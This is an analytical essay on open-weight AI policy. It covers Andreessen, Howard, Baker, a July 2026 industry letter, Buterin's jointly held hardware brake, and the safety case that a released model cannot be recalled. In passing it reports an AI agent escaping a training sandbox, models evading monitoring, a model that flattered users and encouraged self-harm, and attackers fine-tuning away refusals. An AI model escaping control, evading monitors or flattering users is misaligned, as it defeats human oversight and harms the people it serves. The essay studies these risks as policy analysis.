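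Andreessen wanted large companies and startups to build AI as fast as they could, with no regulatory barriers to open source. He thought governments and companies should use AI to defend against criminals, and he saw a greater danger in the possibility that China might achieve global dominance in AI.

On this view, free models limit what a dominant company can do, because its customers can switch to them. A rule that only closed models can satisfy would remove that alternative. This is a good argument against the February version of SB 1047, if the bill is read broadly. It is weaker against a rule requiring a company to be able to stop models on its own servers, which costs a hosting company little and doesn't prevent anyone from competing with it.

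The remark about motives looks weaker since September 2026, when an OpenAI agent got onto the internet from a training sandbox. The agent did not need to be alive or hate anyone to do something its developer had not intended.

In his letter, Ramaswamy pointed out that making biological weapons and carrying out large cyberattacks are already crimes, and argued that regulation should punish bad conduct instead of targeting the technology. The firm's policy staff continued to press for this in 2025. Punishing misuse works best on people who fear it and whom the police can find. It is less effective against attackers in other countries, or for accidents so large that no penalty could make up for them.

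The argument about China is harder to assess. Ramaswamy wrote that Chinese companies were catching up quickly and that this made it the worst time to burden American developers. Chinese open-weight models have since become the most widely used, so he was right to take them seriously. But Chinese companies can download a published American model as easily as American companies can, so publishing can help the United States lead only if being the world's preferred supplier is worth more than keeping the technology from rivals.

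### Howard on the rich and the ruthless

Mozilla published its Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness on 31 October 2023, the day before governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. The signatories included Yann LeCun and the journalist Maria Ressa. They accepted that people could abuse open models but said the same of proprietary ones, and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They wanted regulation to support independent research, accountability and new competitors, and warned that hasty rules could concentrate power.

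Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, had made the argument about power more fully that July in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models, and possibly licences to develop or deploy them. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

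Howard notes that a language model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee such a tool will never cause harm. A regulator who insists on that guarantee must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow access only through a narrow, controlled service such as ChatGPT. The developer's staff still have the full model, so they can fine-tune it, study its internal workings, run it without restrictions and use it to build a better one.

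Howard argues that if AI becomes extremely powerful, anyone competing for money or power will need the same access to it as their rivals. Large companies and governments can pay to train their own models, at a cost he put at about $100 million. Others can get the weights through bribery, blackmail or hacking, because weights are just numbers and easy to copy. Ambitious people can also seek jobs at the companies that have the models or the agencies that license them. Restriction then leaves the strongest models with those who can train or steal them, while everyone else has the limited service. Howard expected this gap in power to end in oppression or violence.

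This argument gets stronger as AI becomes more powerful. Howard thought licensing would prove unnecessary but tolerable if progress stalled. But if AI became the most powerful technology in history, he thought, excluding most people from it would be a disaster. Safety researchers usually see a model's power as a reason to hold it back.

Howard makes a good case that a ban on releasing weights cannot keep them from everyone dangerous, but he does less to show that publishing them would be better. As with Zuckerberg's point about Chinese theft, publication also reaches people who could never have stolen the weights. Delay is useful even if the weights eventually leak, because defenders can use the time. Howard replies that most people are not "Bad Guys" and will use the models to create and protect. That may be enough against fraud, where many small defences add up, but it is less reassuring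 about a weapon that one person could use before the majority could respond.

He also thought restrictions could not be enforced without surveillance of personal computers, since volunteers could connect their gaming machines over the internet to train large models. So far this has mattered less than he expected. The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 come from companies such as Moonshot, Amazon and Meta, which a government can identify. But some of those companies are Chinese, and a licensing board in Washington or Brussels could not stop them from publishing.

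Howard proposes regulating use instead of development. He would hold people liable for harmful applications, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure physical bottlenecks such as laboratories and DNA printers. These measures make sense with or without open weights. He also claims that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That claim is harder to defend now that agents have escaped from training and test environments. If a training run counts as use, rules about use would have to cover what developers do before release.

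Howard himself wrote that open source was no silver bullet and would still require care and cooperation.

### Baker on depending on foreign companies

Mitchell Baker co-founded the Mozilla project and led it for more than 25 years. In *Europe and Open Source AI*, published in July 2026 by the AI and Society Institute in Paris, Baker (2026) uses the June shutdown of Anthropic's models as an example of what it means to depend on a closed model. The shutdown came days after the European Commission announced a strategy to promote open source. The US government lifted its controls within weeks, but Baker wrote that the episode showed that decisions made outside Europe could grant or withdraw access to the best AI.

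This argues more directly against developer-held kill switches than Howard or Andreessen does, and it doesn't assume a greedy developer or a government acting in bad faith. A hospital in Lyon that loses access to its model has the same problem whatever the reason, and it could keep working if it had the weights on its own machines.

Baker also attacks what she calls the "secret is safer" argument. She writes that secrecy protects the company because outsiders can't see its mistakes and regulators have trouble finding violations, while customers have to trust the brand. In Mozilla's early years, people often asked whether its open process made its products less secure. Mozilla answered with Firefox, which it built with volunteers around the world, a public process for handling bugs and rewards for people who reported them. Baker says she also saw how some of the biggest software companies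 of the time worked internally, and that they put convenience and profit well ahead of customers' safety.

Firefox is a good example of public scrutiny improving software, but a weaker guide to releasing model weights. Programmers can read source code and find the faulty line, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights in the same way. People who skip a browser update also mostly put themselves at risk, so they have a reason to install it, whereas someone who wants to misuse a model has every reason to keep the old version.

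Baker cites the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which concluded that the added risk did not justify restricting open weights. It was judging the evidence available in 2024, and models have become far more capable since. She also gives a more recent example from Britain, where the National Health Service made its code private by default after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could find software flaws. Days later, the UK Government Digital Service advised public bodies to keep openness as the default. That advice concerned ordinary source code, though, so it is weak evidence on whether to publish a model that can find the flaws. Baker seems to see the difference, because she writes that whether such abilities help defenders depends on who controls them, who gets access and at what cost, and she treats this as separate from the choice between open and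 closed.

Baker argues in her paper that a licence isn't enough. A European agency that downloads a Chinese model can run it without asking permission, but it doesn't learn how the developer made the model or gain any say over the next one. It has the legal right to continue the project alone (the right to fork) but lacks the experience to do so. She therefore recommends an exit plan for anyone adopting a model whose developer doesn't collaborate with outsiders.

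She also wants rules that keep publicly funded projects public if a company buys or restructures them. The open-source database MySQL shows why. Oracle eventually gained control of it, and its founders worried about Oracle's plans, so they used their right to fork the code and set up a foundation to maintain an independent version, MariaDB. The foundation's version survived when a separate company based on MariaDB later struggled and a private equity firm bought it.

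AI makes this much more expensive. A small group can maintain a database but not train a successor to a frontier model, and Baker acknowledges that she doesn't know how a public-benefit project would pay for one.

### The letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026 a group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a joint letter against broad restrictions on open weights. They were responding to Washington's debate over Chinese models, which Baker reports made up 41 percent of model downloads on Hugging Face over the previous year. By August the signatories included Andreessen Horowitz and Mozilla.

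The letter's signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task, and that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They ask policymakers to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation as a normal technique, but accept that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models need a legal response.

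The main safety argument is that society's reliance on a handful of closed models would create single points of failure. Closed models can suffer a breach, enable misuse or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and each such failure would affect many people at once. Howard made the same point three years earlier.

The argument is most convincing about losing access, since customers of an open-weight model can move to another host. It is less convincing about hidden flaws, which all copies of a model share. Using several models that different teams trained in different ways protects against such flaws, and closed models can provide some of that variety too. Another objection is that open weights leave power concentrated among the companies with the most chips and data.

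The signatories describe the risks of open weights as "real and distinct", and accept that a developer loses control of the weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that governments still shouldn't prohibit open weights, because attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need comparable models. That same month, Hugging Face had used open models to analyse an attack on its own systems after closed ones refused the task. But the letter doesn't describe any model that would be too dangerous to publish, or any way of deciding which models are. The signatories ask governments to avoid "premature" restrictions, which implies that some restrictions might eventually be justified, but they don't say when.

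This vagueness probably helped them gather support. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that dozens of companies signed at first and that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign. By August the list had grown to about 270 names, including Amazon, Palantir, the Linux Foundation and the research group EleutherAI. None of them had to promise to publish anything or give up a kill switch, so OpenAI could sign and still be able to turn off ChatGPT.

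### Different reasons, different interests

Andreessen Horowitz and Mozilla agree that a few companies shouldn't decide who gets to use advanced AI, but they differ on how to limit those companies. Andreessen would rely on competition. He sees little need for a public body to supervise development if customers can leave and new companies can enter the market, and he wrote in 2023 that the government should neither obstruct nor assist startups. Baker wants public money for open projects, a reserved share of public computing capacity, and funding conditions that prevent any single company from taking control of a project.

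Meta's Muse Spark Open gives American startups a strong model to build on and competes with Chinese models. That meets most of what Andreessen Horowitz asks for, although Meta's licence limits commercial use. But the model would fall well short of Baker's standards, because Meta alone decides how to train it and whether to make another.

They also disagree about national leadership. Ramaswamy wanted California to avoid anything that might weaken the United States against China, while Baker wants Europe to depend less on both countries. Andreessen Horowitz would see a world that ran mostly on American open-weight models as a success, but Baker would still want to know who governed those models and whether Europeans could maintain them. The July letter is closer to Andreessen Horowitz's position, as its title suggests, though its request for shared computing power and datasets is closer to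 Mozilla's.

Andreessen Horowitz has a large financial interest in the outcome. It told Wiener in its letter that it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers. One of these is Mistral, which publishes model weights. Many startups also save money by building on free models, so rules that made such models scarcer could reduce the value of the firm's portfolio. The firm has something in common with the bootleggers in Andreessen's comparison, since it profits from the policy it recommends.

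Andreessen Horowitz's reading of a legal definition is easy to check against the bill, regardless of the firm's financial interest. That interest is a better reason for caution about its forecasts, such as the prediction that developers would leave California, which was never tested because the bill was vetoed. Other signatories also have interests. Axios points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips. Mozilla makes open-source products and gains when governments favour them, although Baker says its subsidiaries have historically turned down outside investment to stay focused on their public mission.

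## Defensive acceleration: decentralized technology with a jointly held brake

Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain with no company in charge. He shares Mozilla's distrust of gatekeepers and much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology, but he also wants the world to be able to stop most large-scale AI for a year or two. He doesn't want one company or government to control this brake, so he proposes that several international bodies hold it jointly. They could not use it to stop some people's large machines and leave others running.

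### Two tests for a technology

The thinking behind this proposal goes back to *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), a reply to a manifesto Marc Andreessen had published a month earlier. Buterin agreed that technology has brought enormous benefits, such as the rise in life expectancy over the past century, and that delaying progress by even ten years would do great harm. But he thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed, and that companies maximising profit would not find the right direction by themselves.

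He calls his alternative d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" mainly for defensive, decentralized and democratic. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), written about a year later, he favours technologies that pass two tests:

1. They make defending easier relative to attacking.
2. They do this without handing more power to a central authority.

Indoor air filters pass both tests. They slow the spread of any airborne virus, anyone can install one, and they are hard to use as a weapon. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months, because filters have already slowed it and about 60% of people wear masks or stay home when cheap personal testers warn them to. He contrasts this with a hypothetical "freedom tag", a wearable device that would continuously upload everyone's video and audio for machines to check. The tag might stop some attacks, but it fails the second test.

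Buterin thinks some supporters of decentralized AI neglect the first test. He argues that if attacking is easier than defending, spreading technology widely creates a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody offering protection and then staying in charge permanently. So d/acc doesn't automatically favour publishing a model's weights. An open-weight model easily passes the second test, but it passes the first only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

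Buterin thinks the two tests belong together because democracy does best where defence is easy. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he contrasted island trading powers, which he thought more likely to value freedom, with the open Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. This is a very loose reading of history, but it's plausible that people who can't protect themselves will accept a powerful protector.

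However, some dangers may have no remedy that passes both tests. If engineered viruses improved faster than filters and vaccines, supporters of d/acc would have to accept either more central control or more risk.

### Fear of one project, and of AI nobody controls

Buterin takes the possibility of an AI takeover seriously. In the 2025 essay, he writes that AI could take over by hacking people's computers, creating a terrible plague, or persuading people to trust it or distrust one another. He thinks that if a superintelligence did cause a disaster, a military would probably be responsible.

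He also fears whoever might control AI in the name of safety, because central authorities can themselves be dangerous. He cites Covid, saying that government-funded research may have started the pandemic and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The second example is stronger, since the origin of the virus is still disputed.

In November 2023 Buterin polled people on three social platforms about a technology too dangerous for everyone to use freely. He asked whether they would rather give somebody a monopoly on it or delay it by ten years. Large majorities chose delay over each of the three monopolists he proposed. The result surprised him, though his followers are not a representative sample.

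He returned to the subject on 28 November 2026 in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026). The blogger Scott Alexander had argued against SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the idea that employees who think their AI company is endangering the world should resign and warn the public. Alexander wanted to keep open what he called plan C, in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can and use the lead to make it safer before release. Buterin replied that this amounted to the same thing as openly nationalistic calls for America to win the race. In both cases, people who believe they are the good guys speed up to get there before the bad guys.

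EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reported that Buterin further argued in the essay that if several laboratories followed plan C, each might see the others' decisions as dangerous, and an arms race would result. He also argued that published weights could reduce the closed laboratories' advantage and give more people defensive tools. An earlier EconoTimes report, *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), said he favoured "split model weights" too, which presumably means dividing a model among several holders so that none can run it alone.

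Both men would like a joint brake. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. The two men disagree about what a careful company should do if nobody agrees to a joint brake.

### Liability as the first resort

AI safety researchers made the criticism of Buterin's 2023 essay that he found most compelling. They said his defensive technologies might work if the world had fifty years to build them, but strong AI could arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that. In that case, people would have to slow dangerous technology as well as speed up good technology. In 2025 Buterin answered with two policies, starting with the milder one, legal liability.

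He had not opposed California's SB 1047 on open-source grounds, because its cost thresholds covered only the most powerful models. He thought the bill was too closely tied to the technology of its time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had since trained a leading model for about $6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold. Liability avoids this problem because a court looks at the harm, however much the model cost.

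Buterin would hold users liable first, since they decide what to do with a model. He expects that users who had to pay for harm would want tools that followed their instructions closely, so developers would build fewer systems that act on their own. Liability for users also gives companies less reason to close their models or monitor their customers. Some users are anonymous or too poor to pay for a disaster, but he points out that the average customer is neither, so developers would still want to offer products that were unlikely to get their customers sued.

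He accepts that this may not be enough and that somebody with money, who could be the deployer or the developer, needs a reason to be careful. He describes their liability as a kind of tax on control, under which a company that keeps control over what it builds must use part of that control for the public's purposes.

A developer that has published its weights has given up most of its control, so it would presumably owe less of this tax. That seems fair if the control itself is a danger, but a company could then reduce its legal risk by releasing a model it can't recall. Buterin wasn't very worried about this, because he expected the most powerful models to stay closed. The best models are still closed in December 2026, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind them, so their being closed is less reassuring than it was.

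His most unusual suggestion is to hold people liable when an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A cloud company with badly secured servers would have to pay for some of the damage, which would give it a strong reason to secure them beforehand. This fits d/acc well because it encourages defence everywhere without a central planner. It would be hard on a small hospital with old software, though insurance or public money for repairs might help.

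Liability does little about militaries, as Buterin acknowledges, or about a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. If he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular", he would choose the soft pause.

### How the soft pause would work

Buterin wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by roughly 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. People would use the time to prepare, and he thinks a year of preparing as if for war could be worth a hundred years of complacency. The pause is "soft" because it would exempt laptops and other consumer devices.

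In the more advanced version of the proposal, the brake is part of the hardware:

1. Manufacturers put a small trusted chip in new industrial-scale AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
2. Each week, three major international bodies each issue a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. At least one of the bodies must have no military ties.
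3. The hardware goes online, collects the three signatures and checks them. If all three are valid, it can run for another week.
4. If any signature is missing, the hardware stops when its current permission runs out.

The same three signatures would authorise every device, whoever owned it. Once they were public, nobody could authorise a data centre in Texas without also authorising one in Shenzhen, or the reverse.

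By contrast, the developer of a closed model can cut off one customer or country while still serving everyone else and using the model itself, and its government can order it to do so. Under Buterin's scheme, if the US government pressed a signatory to cut off Chinese data centres, the signatory would have to stop American ones too, so the brake would be of little use against a rival.

The signatories might still send their signatures only to a favoured army. As an optional safeguard, Buterin proposes that the hardware also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, where everyone else could collect them. This would be a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that something is true without revealing anything more.

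The brake would also stop copies that a developer can't. Moonshot has no way to stop Kimi K3.1 Pro on a stranger's rented cluster, but a missing signature would stop the cluster itself, along with any other work on the same machines, including a hospital's harmless use of a closed model. Muse Spark Open would keep running on its two Apple desktops if those counted as consumer hardware.

The soft pause is better suited to slowing a dangerous period of development than to stopping an AI agent that has just escaped. If the signatories saw a danger the day after signing, the machines could run for another six days. OpenAI's central switch, by comparison, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision.

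### Mistaken halts and missed ones

Buterin's rule requires all three signatures, so any one body can stop everything. Suppose each body has a 5% chance of wrongly withholding its signature, perhaps because of a technical fault or a political quarrel, and that these failures are independent. The probability that all three sign is 0.95³, or 85.7%, which leaves a 14.3% chance of a mistaken halt.

Requiring only two of the three signatures would make a shutdown much less likely, because everything would stop only if at least two bodies failed to sign. The probability that exactly two fail is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, and the probability that all three fail is 0.05³, for a total of about 0.7%.

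But the two-signature rule makes it harder to stop when a halt is needed. If each body recognised a real danger and withheld its signature with probability 80%, again independently, the results would be:

| | All three signatures needed | Any two signatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistaken halt | 14.3% | 0.7% |
| Chance of a halt when one is needed | 99.2% | 89.6% |

Moving to the two-signature rule would therefore raise the chance of missing a real danger from 0.8% to 10.4%. Someone who thinks the danger could end civilisation might reasonably accept many mistaken halts to avoid that increase.

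These chances apply every week, however. If each body failed to sign in 5% of weeks, Buterin's three-signature rule would cause about seven mistaken halts a year, and the other rule about one every two and a half years. Keeping the yearly chance of a mistaken halt below 5% under Buterin's rule would require each body to fail no more than about once in 58 years. The bodies could issue signatures several weeks ahead to leave time for repairs, but the machines would then take longer to stop in a real emergency.

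The three bodies might also not be independent. If they all relied on the same intelligence report, they could all miss the same danger. They could also abuse their power deliberately. If all three signatures were required, one body could refuse to sign until it got something it wanted, and everyone's machines would stay off in the meantime. If only two were required, no single body could do this, but two under the same government's influence could keep the machines running over the third's objection.

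### Verdon and the choice to slow down

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded Extropic and writes online as Beff Jezos, is a leading supporter of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose members want technology to advance as fast as possible. He debated Buterin on a podcast from a16z crypto, Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm. *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (a16z crypto, 2026) aired on 25 March, and the firm released it again on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (a16z, 2026). Much of the debate was about whether anyone can steer the acceleration of technology.

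According to Coinlive, Buterin said he would feel safer if artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, arrived in eight years instead of four. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile but a 400-year delay was unacceptable. He wasn't sure humanity could choose the eight-year path.

According to the secondhand account in *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, Verdon argues that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation or decentralized institutions can, and that slowing down would let less scrupulous people get ahead. The second argument is strong against one company or country stopping alone. It is weaker against a brake that stops everyone, but it would apply again if a major country refused to install the chips.

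Hardware is a problem for his first argument. The same article points out that a few companies make the specialised chips and a few others own the largest clusters. Faster progress doesn't obviously spread chips and clusters more widely, and may benefit whoever already has the most.

Buterin's plan depends on that concentration, since inspectors can check a limited number of factories and data centres far more easily than millions of small machines. This is in tension with the rest of d/acc. If networks that pool many people's computers ever became good enough to train frontier models, they would weaken the large companies but also put more AI beyond the reach of the brake.

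### New controllers and missing machines

A natural objection is that the scheme replaces one set of controllers with another, since the signatories could shut down most of the world's AI. But they couldn't use the brake to read users' messages, change a model's values or favour a friendly company, so in those respects they would have far less power than the developer of a closed model. Whoever appointed them or replaced a lost key would also need watching.

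The chip makers are harder to deal with. A manufacturer could secretly leave the trusted chip out of hardware for its own government, or add a second switch that worked on individual machines. Buterin suggests random inspections, which might catch this if governments let inspectors into military data centres, though many would probably refuse. He hopes that building the brake into hardware will at least make exemptions harder to grant than under a law, where an official can write one in.

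Ramaswamy's comparison of kill switches to backdoors in encryption also fits this scheme better than it fit SB 1047, because every machine would contain the same mechanism. Stealing one signatory's key would not be enough to cause a halt, since the machines halt when a signature is missing, or to keep them running against the other two bodies' wishes. An attacker could, however, cause a halt by stopping a signatory from publishing its signature or by finding a flaw in the trusted chip.

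The US already uses export controls on chips to limit who can build advanced AI. Buterin dislikes the assumption behind them that one side deserves trust and the other doesn't. He also thinks it risky for the US to race for a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits, as the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has proposed. He would rather limit everyone equally, even though that requires rivals to cooperate.

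Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) describes a brake that wouldn't need new chips. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, an independent auditor would check the figures, and the companies would shift capacity from making models more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. In one example, the share spent on capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by a year, though they think a year would probably not be enough. Unlike Buterin's plan, theirs would leave customers' services running, but it depends on the auditor seeing all of a company's computing power.

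The other main objection is that too much hardware would escape the brake. Buterin leaves out consumer devices because he doesn't want kill switches in people's laptops or harsh measures against small countries. He doesn't need to stop every machine, since he thinks cutting computing power to a tenth or a hundredth could decide whether people can stop a runaway AI. Hardware already in use is a bigger gap, because his trusted chips would go into new machines. Until those made up most of the world's capacity, a missing signature could not cut computing power by anything close to 90%.

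Even a complete system would work only for a while. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what takes a supercomputer today. A two-year pause would help only if people used it to secure software, clean indoor air and get better at making vaccines quickly.

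## The safety researchers' case: a released model cannot be recalled

Buterin's brake would stop machines already running dangerous AI. Many safety researchers want developers to be more careful earlier, before they publish a model's weights. Their main argument is that a company can't close a model again after publishing it, so while nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, keeping it closed preserves the option to publish later.

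Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". It gives even someone who thinks a model is probably safe a reason to delay its release. The strength of that reason depends on how likely and how severe the danger is, what people lose by waiting, and whether safeguards can survive in a published model. Safeguards that survive would reduce the harm from a mistaken release.

### From Seger to the International AI Safety Report

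Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made an early and detailed version of this argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They thought open release had brought substantial net benefits so far. But they expected that some future models could help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and they warned that a developer could not undo the release of such a model.

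They recommended keeping these models closed "at least initially". A model might become safe to publish later, once society was more resilient and researchers had found better safeguards. Until then, developers could give outside researchers and auditors special access, or release the model to larger and larger groups.

Publishing one model can also weaken the safeguards of others. Seger and colleagues cite researchers who developed attacks on two open models and found that the same attacks worked against closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Developers of closed models can change them in response, but nobody can recall the open models that attackers practise on.

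By 2026 the basic claim had become close to an official consensus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl 2026) drew on the work of more than 100 experts, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers in machine learning, chaired the project. According to the report, nobody can roll back every copy of a published model, though removing it from hosting sites deters many casual wrongdoers. The report doesn't recommend keeping all models closed, and it describes large benefits from open weights, such as adapting a model to a minority language.

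*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), which Bengio also co-authored, compares two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

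Some harm from published models is already happening. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. With language models, the worry is mostly about future harm. As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The lack of such misuse is probably some evidence that the models already available were safe, but very little evidence that much more capable ones would be.

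The argument applies to misaligned models as well as misuse. If a published model has goals its developer did not intend, or a tendency to evade monitoring, any system built on it may inherit those flaws.

### Amodei's statement of 27 July 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the industry letter on open weights in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that once developers release weights "they cannot be withdrawn", and that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use. He therefore thought these models, wherever they came from, could pose a higher risk than closed ones.

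But Amodei did not want to ban open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thought the tests should determine whether open ones were more dangerous. He doubted that wide access always favours defenders, especially in biology.

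Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression. The ability to recall released models would help little here, because such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. To prevent this, he wants tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

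Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute because it sells access to closed models and loses business if customers can get similar ones for free. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, and others had accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business model. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. The irreversibility argument doesn't depend on his motives, and Seger and colleagues, who mostly worked at universities and research institutes, had made it almost three years earlier.

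### What waiting is worth

A simple example shows how the argument works. Suppose a company has just finished training a model, and only the next two years matter. The units are arbitrary:

- Publishing the weights is worth 10 a year to society, on top of whatever people gain from using the model through the company's own service.
- The model is dangerous with probability *p*, and publishing a dangerous model costs 1,000.
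- A year of testing will show for certain whether the model is dangerous.

If the company publishes now, society gets 20 over the two years but takes the risk, so the expected value is 20 − 1,000*p*. If the company waits, society gets nothing extra in the first year. In the second year the company publishes only if the model has turned out to be safe, which has probability 1 − *p*, so the expected value is 10(1 − *p*). Waiting is better when

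10(1 − *p*) > 20 − 1,000*p*

This simplifies to 990*p* > 10, so waiting is the better choice when *p* exceeds about 1%. A company that is 98% sure its model is safe should still wait.

The example also shows that a release expected to do more good than harm can still be worse than waiting. If *p* is 1.5%, publishing now has an expected value of 5, which is better than never publishing. But waiting has an expected value of 9.85, because it keeps almost half of the possible benefit and avoids the danger.

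Supporters of decentralized AI can reply with the same kind of argument. Howard thought that restricting powerful models would concentrate power, which could be as hard to reverse as a release. Suppose waiting brings a 1% chance of a permanent concentration of power, also with a loss of 1,000. The value of waiting falls by 10, to −10*p*. Waiting is then better only if 990*p* > 20, which raises the threshold for *p* to about 2%.

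| Chance that the model is dangerous | Publish now | Wait a year | Wait a year, with a 1% chance of power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15 | 9.95 | −0.05 |
| 1.5% | 5 | 9.85 | −0.15 |
| 3% | −10 | 9.7 | −0.3 |

At 1.5%, the reply is enough to change the decision. Each additional percentage point in the chance of power concentration raises the threshold by about one point. Once both choices could lead to an irreversible disaster, irreversibility alone no longer favours waiting, and people have to compare how likely and how bad each disaster would be.

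The 1% figure for power concentration seems too high for one company delaying one model by a year, but it might be too low for a policy that kept every strong model closed indefinitely. The reply is therefore more convincing against permanent restriction than against a short delay.

The size of the harm also matters much. If the harm from a dangerous release were 100 instead of 1,000, waiting would be better (leaving out power concentration) only if *p* were above about 11%. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger for a model that might help somebody start a pandemic than for one that might help with petty fraud.

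Real tests are also imperfect. If a year of testing missed half of all dangerous models, the original threshold would double to about 2%. It would also rise to 2% if the company never published the model even after it passed the tests, because waiting would then have no value. The company could easily decide not to publish, since a strong model that has passed its tests is also a good product to sell.

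Waiting also keeps the option open only if the weights stay secret. Seger and colleagues note that Meta released its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and the weights leaked a week later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

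Finally, the example assumes that no rival publishes an equally dangerous model during the year. This is a strong assumption, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best closed models.

### A more detailed model

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four policies mathematically. A developer can keep a model on its own servers, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it immediately with safeguards, or publish it immediately with minimal restrictions. In the paper's analysis, publishing causes a one-time loss because nobody can recall the copies. Keeping the model hosted can also cause a one-time loss, for example if a government captures the provider or its service fails for everyone at once.

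Under Commey's starting values, which are illustrative assumptions, the best policy is to let defenders go first and publish later. Commey then varied thirteen of the values across 2,048 combinations. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first policy in 31.3%, hosted access in 18.3% and minimally restricted publication in 6.8%. Hosted access was best in 25.8% of cases when its one-time cost was in the lowest quarter of the range, but in only 12.7% when that cost was in the highest quarter. The decentralizers make the same point in their reply, though Commey's model includes many more variables.

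These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, and they are not the chances that each policy is right. With narrower ranges, hosted access was best only 7.7% of the time, and with wider ones it was best 32.3% of the time, almost as often as publication with safeguards. Each policy was best for some inputs, so the model can't settle the dispute until somebody measures those inputs.

Publication with safeguards does well partly because Commey assumes that safeguards discourage many casual wrongdoers, even though a sophisticated attacker can remove them.

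### Safeguards added after training

A published model would be much less worrying if its safeguards lasted. The developer has to build them in before release, which is why, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), every step before release matters more when the release can't be undone.

Developers usually add safeguards after the main training, for example by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that the dangerous ability is still in the model, so an attacker can bring it out again. Some researchers have tried to make such safeguards resist further training, and often report success against thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues found that these defences were much weaker when other people attacked them. The best then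 lasted only several hundred steps, where a step is one round of small adjustments to the weights. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Never teaching the model the dangerous material seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and removed text related to biological threats from the training data. They first searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list. Their stricter filter removed all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. In the final phase, a milder version used a small language model to check the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. This checking took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

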